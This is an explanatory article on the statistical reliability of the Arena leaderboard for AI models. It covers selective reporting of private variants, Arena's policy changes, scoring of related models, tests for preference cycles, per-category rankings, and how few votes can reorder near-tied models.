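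Cohere researchers also tried this on the live platform. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores still benefits from such random differences. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap slightly wider than chance would usually produce.

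New votes gradually reduce the part of a model's score due to luck. If luck added 22 points to a score based on 1,000 votes and the model then receives 2,000 more, the expected inflation falls to about 7 points. A score based only on the new votes would have no expected inflation, provided the developer releases the same model it tested.

### Arena's reply and later rules

Arena denied having a secret policy that favoured large companies. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that it had helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear. It confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to improve visitors' experience.

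The table compares the audit's five recommendations with Arena's latest policy.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's latest policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Arena gives private results to the developer and removes the variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to the system's constraints |
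| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas; Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or beaten by cheaper ones |
| Return to the 2024 rule for choosing pairs | Typically uniform sampling, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |

Arena has thus become more open about retirements but still allows selective reporting. Since September 2025, it has reduced the effect of luck by marking the score of an anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

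Singh and colleagues say they saw no evidence that the platform was using its 2024 pairing rule. Restoring the rule would save few votes, but it would help treat developers equally, because it gives extra battles to pairs that have had few, regardless of who made the models.

### Close relatives and a single scale

Bakshi and colleagues tested whether the log of 1.8 million votes fits one Bradley-Terry score per model. They expected trouble with close relatives, such as two versions of the same model. People comparing near-copies can only judge the few details in which they differ, so even a small improvement may decide the vote. They therefore fitted

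log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j)

where s is a model's score and k depends on how closely the two are related. Unrelated models have a k of 1. Leaving out ties, the researchers estimated k at 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%.

The larger Llama 3 model won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller one, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against the same other models. A release of 135,634 votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, but had too few votes to measure it precisely.

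The ranking hardly changed when the researchers allowed for the exaggerated gaps between related models. The largest change was 8 Elo points, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, so the exaggerated gaps had little influence on the scores.

Close matching could weaken this protection, because related models often have similar scores and so would often be paired with each other. If all the votes on two versions came from their direct battles, a gap that should be 50 points would appear to be about 68.

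A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should still compare them directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many were collected, because the standard rating model mispredicts results between related models.

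### Are there cycles among AI models?

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, would be a more serious problem, but they can also appear in stored votes by chance. If three models are equally strong and no pair is tied, the recorded majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. Some of the cycles that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found may have arisen by chance.

A better test is whether allowing cycles improves predictions of votes not used to fit the model. Bakshi and colleagues tried a model that describes each competitor by several numbers and can represent cycles. At best, it and the other flexible models they tested reduced prediction error by about 0.02% across all votes, and they did worse on pairs absent from the training data. If these votes contained strong, widespread cycles, such a model should have reduced the error more.

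The result doesn't rule out weak cycles among nearly equal models. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) points out that failing to detect cycles is not evidence that there are none. Most tests look for evidence against the assumption that preferences are consistent, whereas Toyoda's looks for evidence against the assumption that there is a cycle somewhere. It supports consistency only if the votes provide evidence against a cycle in every group of three.

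Ruling out a cycle takes many votes when the models are close. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 55% of the time. By Toyoda's formula, about 420 votes per pair give roughly an even chance of confirming the order at the 5% error level. If the win rates are 52%, the same chance requires about 2,650 votes per pair. Cycles are therefore hardest to exclude among the closely matched leaders, whose order attracts the most attention. The theory requires the same number of votes for each pair, which arenas don't have, and Toyoda tested it only on simulated data.

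### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Models have different strengths, so an arena can publish a separate ranking for each subject, but each ranking is then based on fewer votes. Arena's category for expert-level questions includes only 5.5% of all prompts. If those votes are as informative as the others, a margin of error of 6 points on the overall leaderboard becomes about 26 points on the expert one.

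*Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) reduces this loss by sharing information across related subjects. Its method describes every model by a few underlying abilities and assigns each subject a weight for each ability. For example, a model might have a general ability of 1.0 and a coding ability of 0.6. If both programming and creative writing give general ability a weight of 1, but programming gives coding a weight of 0.8 and creative writing gives it 0.1, the model's scores are 1.48 for programming and 1.06 for creative writing. Every vote on programming then also helps to estimate the model's general ability, which makes the estimate of its creative writing score more accurate.

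The researchers tested the method on Arena votes for thirty leading models in ten categories. When votes were scarce, it identified the best models in each category more reliably than separate Bradley-Terry fits did. It also sorts models into three groups: those certainly among the top few, those certainly not, and those that can't be placed from the available votes. It left fewer models unplaced than the separate fits did. The gain depends on the categories requiring some of the same abilities. If one category requires an ability that the others don't, the method may wrongly pull its ranking towards theirs.

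Model rankings can also vary with the prompt. Sargent and colleagues cite 2026 work by Avelar Menendez and colleagues that constructs confidence sets for prompt-specific rankings. A user with a narrow purpose could use these sets to check whether the evidence favours one model for that kind of prompt, instead of relying on an average over all users' prompts.

### How few votes can change the order

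Removing very few votes can reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores. In an example ranking that LMArena published from the 2025 release of about 135,000 votes, one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1074.80 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1074.48. The published variance for the Gemini model implies that removing one of its wins would lower its score by about 0.08 points. Removing about five well-chosen wins, or 0.004% of all the votes, would therefore put DeepSeek-R1 ahead.

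The top of that ranking was much more stable. The leader was 26 points ahead, and an analyst would have to remove about 140 of the second model's losses to move that model into first place. This difference isn't visible in a list of ranks, where the gap is one place in both cases.

Arena's routine data cleaning removes far more than five votes. In July 2025, Arena tightened its limits on repeated prompts, which filtered out around 10% of votes. It also removed votes on prompts that tried to make a model reveal its identity, and since September 2025 it has excluded people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Such filters help guard against deliberate manipulation, which can change a ranking, and Singh and colleagues cite several studies of that risk. But any reasonable change to the filters may swap the order of models whose scores are almost equal, so a lead of less than a point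 is not a good reason to choose one model over another.

### A leader that could be twenty-ninth

Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

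Sargent and colleagues report that the top model on the mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each. There were too few votes to separate the leader from 28 other models.

Pairing these models with closer opponents would hardly reduce the number of votes needed. If all 29 have scores within 60 Elo points of each other, even a battle between the highest and the lowest provides 97% as much information as a perfectly even one, so better matching could save at most 3% of the votes. If their scores are also evenly spaced, neighbours are about 2 points apart. Measuring one such gap with a margin of error as small as the gap would take about 116,000 votes comparing the two models directly on mathematics prompts.

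Arena could gain more by leaving weaker models out of these battles. If the platform has 100 active models and draws pairs uniformly, restricting mathematics prompts to the 29 contenders would give each of them about 3.4 times as many votes and shrink their error margins by almost half. But the other 71 models would get no new mathematics votes, and the leader's worst possible rank would still be about 16.
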